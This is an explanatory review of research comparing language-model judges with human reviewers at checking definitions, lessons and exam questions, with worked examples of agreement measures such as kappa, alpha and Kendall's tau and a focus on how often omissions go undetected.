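# How reliably language models check their own educational content, compared with human reviewers

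## What is being checked, and how reliability is measured

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write from very large collections of text. Teachers, publishers and dictionary makers now use them to write definitions, explanations, quiz questions and whole lessons, and some then ask a model to check the result before a student sees it. To measure whether that check is as reliable as review by a knowledgeable person, we need to define what counts as a fault and what a figure like "85% agreement" means.

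People want automatic checks because generating teaching material has become so quick. Lo Duca's *From Content Generation to Content Validation* describes material that once took hours or days to produce and now takes minutes, so that judging it is the slow part of the work. Degiovanni, Morales and colleagues (2026) built the checks in *Robust LLM-as-a-Judge Validators for Assessing the Quality of Educational Exams* with a company that supplies assessment tools in 194 countries and more than 30 languages. No staff of reviewers could read everything such a company might generate. Quality still matters at that scale, and *Auto-Evaluation* (2025), from the publicly funded British curriculum body Oak National Academy, names accuracy, safety and pedagogical rigour as the special demands on AI tools for schools. For a small, one-off job, though, preparing the data and validating the model's output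 can take more effort than doing the work by hand, according to Ralli, Di Nunzio and colleagues in *Exploring the Human–AI Continuum in Terminology Management*.

### Who does the checking

In self-validation, a model checks content it wrote itself. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) formalize this in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. A model is asked to produce something with a stated property, such as an example of a concept, and a new prompt then asks the same model whether the output has that property. If it answers yes, the two steps agree. The test is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing whether the example is good, but this also limits what it can establish.

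A producer can instead give the text to a different model, or to a human reviewer, meaning a teacher, subject expert, lexicographer or trained annotator. The term "model judge" covers any language model that rates or checks a text, whether or not it wrote the text. People often use "self-validation" for all checking by AI, which causes confusion. For *KoNeoBench* (2026), a test set of newly coined Korean words, GPT-5.4 wrote definitions, Gemini scored them, and a lexicography expert scored 250 of them. Comparing Gemini's scores with the expert's gives evidence of how well Gemini judges GPT-5.4's work, but not of how well GPT-5.4 would have checked its own.

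A second, different model may catch a mistake that the model that wrote the content would repeat, but its check is not fully independent, because language models learn from similar text and can share errors. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a conceptual paper, classifies a second model's answer as "external but not independent" and counts only things like a measurement or the result of running a program as independent.

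Who makes the final decision also matters. Ralli and colleagues distinguish work in which a model proposes drafts and an expert selects and validates them from work in which the model produces the final entry and people only monitor it. An error rate that is tolerable in the first kind of work can be dangerous in the second.

### What can be wrong with a definition or an explanation

The international terminology standard, ISO 704 (ISO, 2022), includes a section on deficient definitions, such as circular and inaccurate ones. Ralli and colleagues build on that standard with their own criteria. A definition should describe the concept correctly for its field, begin with the next broader concept and add the characteristics that set this one apart, avoid circularity ("a teacher is a person who teaches"), suit its context in level of detail, be up to date and rest on traceable sources. These criteria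 are sensible, but Ralli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested them in practice. For exam questions, Degiovanni and colleagues list criteria that include correctness, clarity, difficulty and whether students at the given grade have the necessary background.

Most problems in teaching content fall into a few categories, and a lesson on prime numbers can illustrate all of them.

- A false statement: "All prime numbers are odd." The number 2 is prime.
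- An inconsistency: the lesson excludes 1 from the primes on one page and includes it in a list of primes on the next.
- Vagueness: "A prime is a number that generally can't be broken up." A student could not use this to decide about 9.
- An unsuitable level: a definition in the language of abstract algebra, correct in every word, for a class of nine-year-olds.
- An omission: the lesson lacks something it should contain, such as a condition, an exception, a word sense or a step.

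A false statement is a commission error, which is anything in the content that is wrong or does not belong, and a reviewer can point to it in the text. Judging the level takes outside information because the text alone does not show who will read it, so Degiovanni and colleagues included the students' grade in the prompt. Published criteria do not always list omissions separately. In the exam criteria, they are part of correctness, which requires that a solution "contains no errors or omissions". A judge that gives a single yes-or-no answer on that criterion does not distinguish errors from omissions.

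### A definition that is true and still wrong

Many people learned the definition "A prime number is a whole number divisible only by 1 and itself." This is true of every prime. A meaning-consistency check, which tests whether a statement agrees with the source, the concept or the rest of the text, will not flag it.

The test in the other direction is whether every number that fits the definition is prime. The number 1 fits, because the only whole number that divides it is 1, which is also itself, but 1 is not prime. The sentence is missing the words "greater than 1". The exclusion matters because a central theorem of arithmetic depends on it: every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. If 1 were prime, 6 could be written as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and so on.

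A definition must be true of everything it names and of nothing else. A reviewer can test the first requirement by comparing a definition of prime numbers with known primes. To test the second, the reviewer must think of a number that the definition wrongly includes, and nothing on the page suggests which number to try. Yin describes the same gap in mathematics checkers that work by substitution. If someone solves x² = 2x and answers only "x = 2", the answer passes because 4 = 4, and substitution doesn't reveal the missing solution, x = 0.

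Leaving words out can also make a definition too narrow. Ralli and colleagues take their definition of "personal data" from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The definition covers any information relating to a person who can be identified "directly or indirectly". It could be shortened to "information that identifies a person or allows a person to be identified". This version omits the mention of indirect identification and covers only information that helps identify a person, rather than "any information relating to" them, though nothing in it is plainly false.

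### When leaving something out is a fault

Section 6.1 of ISO 704 requires a definition to give the essential characteristics, which distinguish the concept from others, and leaves full detail to encyclopaedias. A reviewer can therefore test a definition by adding the missing words and checking whether the set of things that fit it changes. The prime-number sentence has an omission because adding "greater than 1" would exclude a number that currently fits. It also leaves out that there are infinitely many primes and that 2 is the only even one, but this is acceptable brevity because adding those facts wouldn't change which numbers fit.

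The test works less well for an explanation or a lesson, which has no such set. For these, the reviewer needs a reference, an outside standard (such as an expert definition, source text, curriculum or rubric) that settles what the content should contain. What it should contain also depends on the intended reader. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) reports that models asked to define a word in simple language tend to give one meaning and drop the others. One meaning may be enough for a child who has just met "bank" in a story about a river, provided it is the right one, but a dictionary entry should include the others.

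Checking content depends heavily on the reference it is compared with, as research on medical notes shows. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations, and used the transcripts to establish which facts each note should contain. They acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately omit some of those facts. When two leading models graded how much each detail mattered, their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, agreement between graders rose to 0.66, but the models and some of the items also changed between the two runs, so the rubric may not account for all of the increase. Teaching material is harder to check in one respect, because a definition written from scratch has no transcript and someone must first decide what it should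 include.

### Measuring agreement

Most studies in this field have people and a model rate the same items, then report how closely the ratings match, which is called inter-rater agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, lists nine commonly used measures of agreement. These measures can give very different impressions of the same data.

Imagine that a teacher and a model judge each sort 100 definitions into sound and faulty, with these results:

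| | Teacher: faulty | Teacher: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Model judge: faulty** | 3 | 7 |
| **Model judge: sound** | 7 | 83 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the teacher give the same verdict, here 3 + 83 = 86 out of 100. A judge that approved every item without reading it would score higher, because it would agree with the teacher on 90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains it, kappa is the proportion of agreement that remains once chance agreement is out of the picture:

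κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, both raters call 90% of the definitions sound and 10% faulty. If they assigned those labels at random in the same proportions, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Their observed agreement is 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, which is poor. For the judge that approves everything, observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

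Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 model judges with human experts on MT-Bench, a standard collection of paired chatbot answers, and found that a judge with "85% agreement" has a kappa of roughly 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If both raters used each of two labels half the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. They left pairs that people called ties out of the percentage, but seemingly not out of the kappa, so the two figures may describe somewhat different sets of items.

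Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can count a near miss as less serious than a wide one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers score four explanations from 1 to 5. One gives 1, 2, 4, 5 and the other gives 2, 2, 4, 5. They match on three of four, and alpha is 0.95 when disagreement is measured by squared distance. If the second reviewer had given the first explanation a 5 instead of a 2, they would still match on three of four, but alpha would fall to 0.22. Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.8, but human raters often fall short of that. On MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7% raw agreement between people but an alpha of only 0.478. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without a human score on the same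 task. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) makes this comparison and calls a model judge human-like only if its kappa is close to the average between human raters, which was 0.801 on the paper's material.

Rank correlation instead measures how similarly two raters order the items. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the raters order alike minus the share they order differently, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Spearman's rho compares each item's position in the two rankings. If a teacher and a model rank four explanations and differ only in swapping two neighbours, they order five of the six pairs alike and one differently. Tau is then (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67, and rho is 0.8.

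These measures compare only the order of scores. If a teacher gives four pieces of work 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10 and a model gives them 7, 8, 9 and 10, the rank correlation is perfect, even though the two never agree on a score and the model would pass work that the teacher would send back. This is harmless when the aim is to find the better of two explanations. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses Spearman's rho for that kind of comparison, and reports 0.707 between model scores and those of experienced mathematics tutors for overall quality. Within that score, the correlation was 0.787 for how caring a response was and 0.541 for how useful it was.

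High repeatability is no substitute for these other measures, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts every time but also clearly favoured an answer because of its place in the pair.

### Detection, false alarms and the faults that averages hide

For someone deciding whether to publish a lesson, two measures are more direct than agreement. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. If the teacher in the table above judged every definition correctly, the model judge caught 3 of 10 faulty definitions (a detection rate of 30%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 90 sound ones (a false-alarm rate of about 8%). Some papers call the detection rate "recall"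 and also report "precision", the share of flags that are correct, which here is 3 out of 10. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate have to be read together, because a judge can detect every fault by flagging everything. One judge that Fox and colleagues tested, a GPT-family model, flagged 40.3% of the clinical notes with a missing fact, but also 31.8% of the notes with nothing wrong. Fox and colleagues treat detection as usable only if false alarms stay at 10% or below. They also measure paired discrimination, which is how often a judge scores a flawed text lower than its corrected version, with ties counting as half. Six correct pairs, two ties and two wrong pairs would score 0.7, and random guessing would average 0.5. This is a generous test, because in ordinary use nobody has the corrected version.

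Average scores can hide a fault completely. *Towards Automated Lexicography* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and three people score definitions for learner's dictionaries, and the mean scores were 87.0 for the model and 87.1, 89.0 and 88.5 for the people. These means suggest that the model's marks were at about the right level overall, but they don't show that it and the people took marks off the same definitions. Similarly, in *KoNeoBench*, the expert also tended to rate highly the definitions that Gemini scored highly, but Gemini may have been more lenient about factual errors. The paper recommends using Gemini's scores to compare models, not to measure quality in absolute terms.

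A model judge's scores can agree closely with a teacher's even when the judge misses every error of one kind. Suppose 5 definitions in 100 lack an essential condition, as the prime-number sentence does, and the teacher takes 10 points off each. The model judge detects none of these missing conditions, a detection rate of zero, but otherwise gives exactly the teacher's scores. The two averages then differ by half a point, and 95% of the items get identical scores. If scores in general vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets is about 0.98.

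The problem is harder to detect if the teacher also misses the condition, because the two sets of ratings then agree perfectly and no statistic computed from them can reveal the error. Researchers get around this by planting errors, so that they know what a reviewer should find. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Judging Is Not Enumerating*, 2026) planted both wrong and missing entries in answer keys, and models caught the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the missing ones.

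## How reliable human reviewers are

A model that checks content "as reliably as a human reviewer" could be very good or quite poor, depending on the reviewer. Reviewers disagree about what counts as an error and overlook errors they would recognise at once if someone pointed them out.

### Agreement about errors in definitions

Some of the most relevant evidence on reviewer agreement comes from a 2022 study of machine-written definitions of scientific terms. Three systems, all older than ChatGPT, each wrote a simple and a technical definition of each of 50 terms. Two trained annotators, one of them an author of the study, judged whether each of the 300 definitions contained factually incorrect information and rated the extent of any errors from 1 to 4. Their yes-or-no judgments had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59, well below the conventional threshold of 0.8 for reliable agreement.

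In *ReproHum #0033-05*, Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on the same definitions with two psychology PhD students, who could look things up online. The researchers also gave the medical definitions to two medical students, and the physics definitions to a physics student and a PhD-level physics professional.

| Raters | Definitions | At least one rater saw an error | Both saw an error | Alpha, error or not | Alpha, severity |
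|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 300 | 60% | 40% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Psychology students | 300 | 78% | 54% | 0.466 | 0.132 |
| Medical students | 174 | 73% | 58.6% | 0.682 | 0.507 |
| Physics pair | 42 | 95.2% | 92.9% | 0.790 | 0.369 |

These percentages imply that the original annotators gave the same verdict on 80% of the definitions and the psychology students on 76%. In both studies, about a third of the flagged definitions were flagged by only one person. Without an answer key, it is impossible to tell whether the other person missed an error or the first raised a false alarm.

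The repetition also overturned the study's ranking of the three systems. Both original annotators saw errors in only 16% of the definitions from the best system, but both psychology students saw errors in 57% of them, which made it the worst of the three. Belz, Thomson and colleagues organised this and seven other repetitions, and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (2025) classes the study's reproducibility as poor. Human judgements are sometimes more stable. In another of the eight repetitions, raters picked the best and worst of four summaries, and the results were almost identical to the original ones.

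Subject knowledge seems to help. The medical students gave the same verdict on 86% of their definitions, and Florescu and colleagues conclude that only experts should evaluate definitions in their field. But the alphas cover different sets of definitions, so the difference from the psychology students may partly reflect the definitions themselves. The physics alpha is also unstable. It covers 42 definitions of only seven terms, and the two raters disagreed on one. If one of them had flagged one more definition, alpha would have fallen from 0.79 to about 0.48.

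Part of the disagreement may be about omissions. The annotators had to say whether a definition contained incorrect information, which left it unclear how to judge one that was true but incomplete. They all found incomplete definitions hard to grade, and some gave middling severity scores because a definition was vague or oversimplified. One rater with a medical background insisted that medical information "should be complete, very clear and precise". Someone with that standard may flag a definition that another careful reader would pass. Afterwards, the annotators said more detailed instructions on completeness would have helped.

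Speed may also affect how reliable reviewers are. The psychology students took about three hours on average, or roughly 36 seconds per definition, which was half the time the researchers had estimated.

### What physicians missed in AI-drafted messages

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) reports an experiment that used planted errors to measure what people miss. The experiment is medical, but it bears on whether people, like the models, are poor at noticing omissions.

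Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists significant errors in four of the drafts: one had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition, for a stomach bug.

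The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error, a detection rate of 25% to 35%. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and that only one physician addressed all four. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must therefore have edited it without fixing the error, so an edit doesn't prove that the physician checked the draft properly.

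The first two errors are wrong statements and the last two are closer to omissions. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each kind. By contrast, the models that Chen and colleagues tested on answer keys were far better at catching wrong entries than missing ones. Fox and colleagues infer that people miss omissions, but no more often than they miss wrong statements. They call the comparison only indicative, because they ran no human baseline themselves and the two tasks are very different.

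That caution is justified, because four errors are far too few to separate the effect of an error's type from how hard each one was to spot. The ketoacidosis reply also combines both types, since it omits the emergency and gives a wrong explanation instead. And the physicians could compare the draft with the patient's message, a cue that a teacher reading a definition usually lacks. The study is good evidence that experts often overlook omissions, but weak evidence that they notice omissions as readily as other errors.

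Fox and colleagues also collected other medical figures, which are higher but come from easier tasks. Clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions in a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026). Twelve radiologists tested by Shen and colleagues (2026) caught 61.8% of missing words on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%, but a reader could detect these gaps from the text itself.

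In Biro's experiment, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been less vigilant because most of the drafts, 14 out of 18, were sound. If so, the problem gets worse as models improve, because a reviewer who encounters one fault in 500 lessons has less reason to stay alert than one who encounters four in 18.

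Experts also leave things out when they write the reference texts used to judge other work. Fox and colleagues used models to compare 98 clinician-written reference notes with the consultation transcripts, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of all discrepancies, material or not, were missing facts. No human adjudicated the results, so the true rate may be lower. If an expert's reference definition leaves out a condition, a check against it won't catch the same omission in other texts.

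### When a model points out the oversight

In one study, people rechecked their own judgements after a model had disagreed with them. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) describes building an ontology, a structured map of how concepts relate, for workplace skills at Amazon. Four annotators judged 973 pairs of concepts on whether the first was essential to the second. A reviewer faces a similar question when deciding whether a missing condition matters.

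All four gave the same answer on only 22% of the pairs. Much of the disagreement came from the scale, which used words such as "critical" and "significant" that each person read differently. The group replaced these with "always", "usually", "often" and similar words, and counted a concept as required only if it was always necessary. For example, verbal communication is always necessary for mentoring, but written communication is only sometimes necessary. They then spent about 50 hours settling the disputed pairs. Their first answers matched the settled ones 69% of the time, not much better than the 66% from answering "not required" every time.

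Itoku and colleagues then gave Claude models the same task. The model's answer differed from the settled human answer on 16 of the 324 test pairs. In nine of these, only the model considered a concept essential, and in the other seven, only the people did. The annotators reread all 16 along with the model's reasoning and decided that the model was right every time.

This shows that careful people can still overlook a requirement after hours of discussion, and accept the correction when they see it. It doesn't establish that the model was right in all 16 cases, because the annotators knew which answer was the model's and read an argument for it but none for their own. Nobody tested whether they would have accepted a well-written argument for a wrong answer as readily. They also didn't recheck the 308 pairs on which they and the model agreed, so any mistakes they shared with the model would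 have gone unnoticed.

The study's main comparison, an F1 of 0.97 for the best model against 0.68 for people, is also unfair. The human score comes from people's first answers, which they gave before agreeing on what "required" meant, while the model had up to 200 worked examples with the settled answers.

Human reviewers do not typically agree this closely. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Bergman and colleagues (2026) in which ten clinicians judged whether the faults flagged by a model judge were genuine. The clinicians' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24. A model's flag may help a reviewer notice something new, but reviewers can still disagree about whether it is a fault.

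### Teachers and AI-written material

In interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), ten educators said they had noticed a model make false or invented statements, and many said they used models mainly for material they could review before students saw it. One said, "We always double check." The interviews don't show how many errors teachers catch, and regular checking can still miss most of them, since the physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts were also reviewing every message.

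Observational evidence is more mixed. In *Beyond Text* (2025), schoolteachers created learning material with Claude, and the paper describes some of them as "surprisingly uncritical" of what it produced. Claude made one teacher an animation of a chain reaction in which dominoes fell without touching one another. She thought it could be useful to have students correct the mistake in class, but this works only if someone notices it. The paper also warns that polished charts and figures can make data look more precise than they are.

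Fluent prose can also make errors harder for reviewers to notice. Kabir and colleagues (2024) studied ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and found that more than half were incorrect. Participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases, and often preferred ChatGPT's answers to correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a much more reassuring result from a British classroom trial, in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, as it drafted messages to students. The tutors flagged factual errors in 5 of 3,617 drafts (0.1%) and found no harmful content. One draft gave the wrong highest common factor for 6 and 9, and another contained a stray word in Chinese characters.

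The trial had no planted errors, so the 0.1% includes only errors that tutors noticed. Even if the tutors caught only a third of the errors, as Biro's physicians did, the true figure would be about 15 drafts, or 0.4%, which is still low. But the tutors were looking for false or harmful content, so a hint that left out an important exception would not have counted. Short conversational messages also have less room for such omissions than full explanations.

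### Students as a last check

If both the model and the teacher miss an error, a student might still catch it. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave 38 engineering students four physics problems with solutions by GPT-5.1, two correct and two incorrect. The students had taken or were taking a relevant course, and were told not to use AI tools. They judged whether each solution was correct and reported how confident they were.

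Students accepted the wrong solutions in only 6 of 76 judgements, a detection rate of 92%. GPT-5.1 had chosen the same wrong answer in most of 100 attempts at each problem, so running it again would probably not have exposed the mistake. Deutsch and Oca conclude that students "do not reliably detect" such errors, which seems too harsh given these figures.

The students were worse at recognising correct work, rejecting correct solutions in 16 of 76 judgements, a false-alarm rate of 21%. Half of the solutions in the survey were wrong, so most of the students' flags were still justified. If only 5% were wrong, 1,000 judgements at the same rates would produce about 46 justified flags and 200 unjustified ones, and a teacher would soon stop following them up. The students might become less suspicious if errors were rarer, but then they would probably miss more of them, as the physicians did.

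The students were highly confident in most of their answers, whether or not they were right, so their confidence was little help in telling good judgements from bad. Students who used AI more often tended to do somewhat worse overall (rank correlation −0.36). So did those who were more confident that they could spot AI errors, though this link was less clear (−0.30). Neither result is firm, because the study covered only 38 students from one university and four questions, and the heavy users may simply have been weaker at physics.

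Each wrong solution in this experiment ended in the wrong option on a multiple-choice question, so a student could work out the answer and compare. Students can't check for an omission this way, because a student who learns the definition of a prime without "greater than 1" would already need to know the correct definition to notice the omission.

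## Model ratings against human ratings of definitions and explanations

A language model's training text almost certainly contains the full definition of a prime number many times, so the model, unlike a student new to the topic, should have the information needed to notice a missing "greater than 1". It is harder to establish whether models use such information when they check a text. In studies that compare model and human ratings, the results depend heavily on whether the judge had a reference and whether the study scored missing content separately from other faults.

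### GPT-4 rating its own articles

In an early test of self-validation, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Wikipedia-Style Survey Generation* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), several models wrote short articles on 99 concepts in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Each article had five sections of 50 to 150 words: introduction, history, key ideas, uses and variations. GPT-4 did best when its prompt included a sample article and a description of what each section should contain. Two experts rated those GPT-4 articles from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and GPT-4 rated them under the same guidelines.

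GPT-4 rated its own articles lower for completeness than the experts did, with an average of 3.93 against their 4.29. Completeness had the lowest average of the six scores for both GPT-4 and the experts, but they largely disagreed about which articles were incomplete. Kendall's tau between their completeness scores was 0.10, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Tau between their factuality scores was 0.24, which is weak but probably not chance (p = 0.01). An editor could have learned from GPT-4's ratings that the articles as a group left things out, but almost nothing about which ones to fix.

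That was a serious weakness, because missing information was the most common fault the experts found, ahead of wordiness and wrong facts.

Noise explains part of the low correlation. GPT-4's completeness scores were only modestly consistent across separate runs (an alpha of 0.32), and scores that unstable can't correlate strongly with other ratings. The experts were more consistent, and about as consistent on completeness (an alpha of 0.55) as on factuality (0.59).

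Gao and colleagues concluded that, with specific guidance, GPT-4's ratings were strongly consistent with human judgement. The averages support that conclusion, but the correlations don't. GPT-4 also rated its own articles slightly higher than human-written articles on the same concepts, regardless of which version experts had preferred in a blind comparison. That test left out completeness and factuality, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 penalised gaps less in its own articles than in human-written ones.

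GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A recent study of dictionary definitions got a much better result, but it used a different model as the judge and gave it a reference.

### Dictionary definitions scored against a reference

In *Towards Automated Lexicography*, GPT-4o wrote definitions of Japanese words for a learner's dictionary, and GPT-5.5, a much later model from the same company, judged them. The writer received a word, its part of speech and its pronunciation, and had to define every sense familiar to most native speakers, in simple vocabulary. The judge then scored each entry from 0 to 100 on four criteria, each of which is a percentage:

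- Precision is the share of the generated definitions that correctly describe a sense in the reference.
- Recall is the share of the senses in the reference that the generated definitions cover.
- Sense specificity is the number of distinct senses left after merging definitions that overlap, as a share of the number of definitions.
- Guideline compliance is the share of definitions that follow the dictionary's style rules, for example on parentheses.

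If the reference entry for "bank" lists a financial institution and the side of a river, and the generated entry has only the first, the generated entry scores 100 for precision and 50 for recall. This study is unusually informative about omissions because missing senses lower recall, which is scored separately from precision.

One of the researchers wrote the reference definitions with the help of existing dictionaries, and a professional lexicographer reviewed and corrected them. The judge could therefore score recall by comparing two short lists, which is much easier than working out from memory which senses of a word are missing.

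To test the judge, the researchers asked four native speakers with backgrounds in language processing to score the same entries for 100 words, using the same rubrics. They excluded the person whose overall scores agreed least with the others', along with four words that had faulty references. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between the judge and each remaining person, and between pairs of people. It also includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers also tried as a judge.

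| Criterion | GPT-5.5 and people | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.533 |
| Recall | 0.539 | 0.256 | 0.465 |
| Sense specificity | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.532 |
| Guideline compliance | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.838 |
| Average of the four | 0.674 | 0.556 | 0.577 |

GPT-5.5 agreed with the human raters on recall slightly better than they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a recent model, given a good list of the senses, can rank entries by how many senses they lack about as well as a careful non-specialist. It doesn't make the model a better reviewer than the people were, because if each person makes a few mistakes of their own, a more consistent rater can match each of them better than they match one another.

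Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the same reference list and rubric as GPT-5.5, but its agreement with human ratings on recall was less than half as strong. On precision, its agreement was much closer to GPT-5.5's. A reference list alone is therefore not enough, and a judge's performance on wrong content is a poor guide to its performance on missing content. Skill at writing definitions doesn't guarantee skill at checking them either. When both models later wrote definitions from a prompt with five examples, GPT-5.5 scored Claude's higher on average than its own (93.5 against 91.7).

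In that later experiment, GPT-5.5 rated its own definitions 98.4 for recall. The high score is plausible because GPT-5.5 tended to list more senses than the reference did. But the human ratings covered only GPT-4o's definitions, so they don't show how well GPT-5.5 checks its own entries.

The headline figure of 0.674 also overstates the agreement about content. It is higher than the figures for precision, recall and sense specificity, probably in large part because it includes guideline compliance, where the judge and the human raters agreed closely about matters such as punctuation. The evidence on recall is more limited than a sample of 100 words suggests. Only about 40% of the words in the full dataset have more than one sense, and recall for the rest can only be 0 or 100.

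The recall score counts whole senses, so it can miss a gap within one. The Japanese verb *yuragu* means to shake and also, of things or feelings, to become unstable. A generated definition gave the second sense only for minds and thoughts. GPT-5.5 gave it 100 for recall, although its written assessment described the definition as slightly narrower than the reference because it omitted things. The score was correct under the rubric, since both senses were present in some form. A definition of a prime number that omits "greater than 1" could also get full marks for recall.

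### Judges with permission to ignore gaps

Other studies give the judge a reference but have it check only whether the meaning matches. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tests how well models understand newly coined Chinese words, and uses a Qwen3 model to mark the models' definitions right or wrong against a reference answer. Under its instructions, the judge must fail a definition that lacks a key meaning, but may pass one that covers only part of the meaning if the core understanding is unaffected.

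This rule is reasonable for testing whether a model knows a new word, since a short answer can show that it does, but it is much less suitable for checking a dictionary entry or a lesson. "A number divisible only by 1 and itself" conveys the core idea of a prime number, so a judge with these instructions might well pass it, even though it wrongly includes 1. A human reviewer with the same instructions might pass it too, and their agreement would count as evidence that the judge is reliable.

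*NeoN* (2025) compares GPT-4o with three human annotators as judges of definitions of new Polish words. Other models, including Llama-70B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the definitions, and GPT-4o marked them as correct or incorrect against human-written references. Two of the annotators marked more definitions as incorrect than GPT-4o did, and the third marked fewer.

GPT-4o chose the model's definition over the human-written one more often than the annotators did, and the annotators didn't know which was which. Gao and colleagues had found that GPT-4 favoured its own writing, but here the definitions came from other companies' models, so using a different model as the judge may not remove a preference for machine-written text. The comparison doesn't show why GPT-4o chose those definitions or whether it overlooked gaps in them.

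### Meanings that disappear in simple language

Teachers often ask for simpler wording, which can make a model leave out whole meanings of a word. In an example from *Simplifications are Absolutists*, GPT-4o mini defined "bat" as an animal, a piece of sports equipment, a verb and a slang term. When the request added "in simple language", the model described only the flying mammal. A meaning-consistency check would probably not flag that answer, because a bat is a flying mammal that is active at night.

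The researchers asked five models to define English nouns with several distinct meanings. They used a normal prompt, one asking for simple language, and one asking for an explanation "like I am 5 years old". They counted a response as complete if it gave all the word's meanings or warned the reader that there might be others. A request for more context, such as "let me know if you have a specific context in mind", counted as a warning.

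The table shows the lowest and highest results among the five models. The last column is for prompts with an added reminder that some words have more than one meaning.

| Prompt | Complete | Gave every meaning | Complete, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69–84% | 37–54% | 64–96% |
| Simple language | 22–44% | 17–31% | 42–78% |
| "Like I am 5" | 1–16% | 1–9% | 30–59% |

Simplifying the language made omissions more common, and the drop is far too large to be explained by errors by the judge. But the middle column shows that even under the normal prompt, every model left out at least one meaning in roughly half of its responses or more. Under that prompt, DeepSeek v3 gave every meaning most often (54%) but had the lowest completeness score (69%), because it seldom added a warning. A warning is useful in a chatbot because the user can ask a follow-up question, but readers of a printed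 glossary can't, so the share of responses with every meaning is the better measure for a glossary.

The same distinction affects the two remedies the researchers tried. The reminder raised completeness by 29 to 51 percentage points for explanations aimed at five-year-olds. Under the normal prompt, the reminder lowered GPT-4o mini's completeness by 17 points because the model almost stopped adding warnings, even though it gave every meaning slightly more often than before.

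The researchers also trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 116 pairs of responses in which the complete one was marked as better. On words it had not seen in training, its completeness for simple-language requests rose from 50% to 76%. Most of that gain came from warnings, as the share of responses with every meaning rose only from 28% to 30%. For explanations aimed at five-year-olds, that share rose more, from 2% to 10%. Nobody tested either remedy on words with a single meaning, where it might prompt needless warnings or invented senses.

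GPT-4o mini was the judge throughout and also one of the five writers. It only had to extract the definitions from each response and note any warning. A separate program then matched those definitions to the meanings listed in WordNet, a large database of English word senses. This comparison showed which meanings were missing, so the judge did not have to identify them.

To test the judge, one of the researchers labelled 450 responses by hand. The judge agreed with the researcher on whether a response gave one meaning or several in 93% of cases (kappa 0.86), and on whether it contained a warning in 86% (kappa 0.71). This is good agreement on two simple questions about what a response contains. However, the labels don't cover the matching with WordNet, which determines whether a particular meaning is missing. Because only one person labelled the responses, the study also can't show how well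 two people would have agreed.

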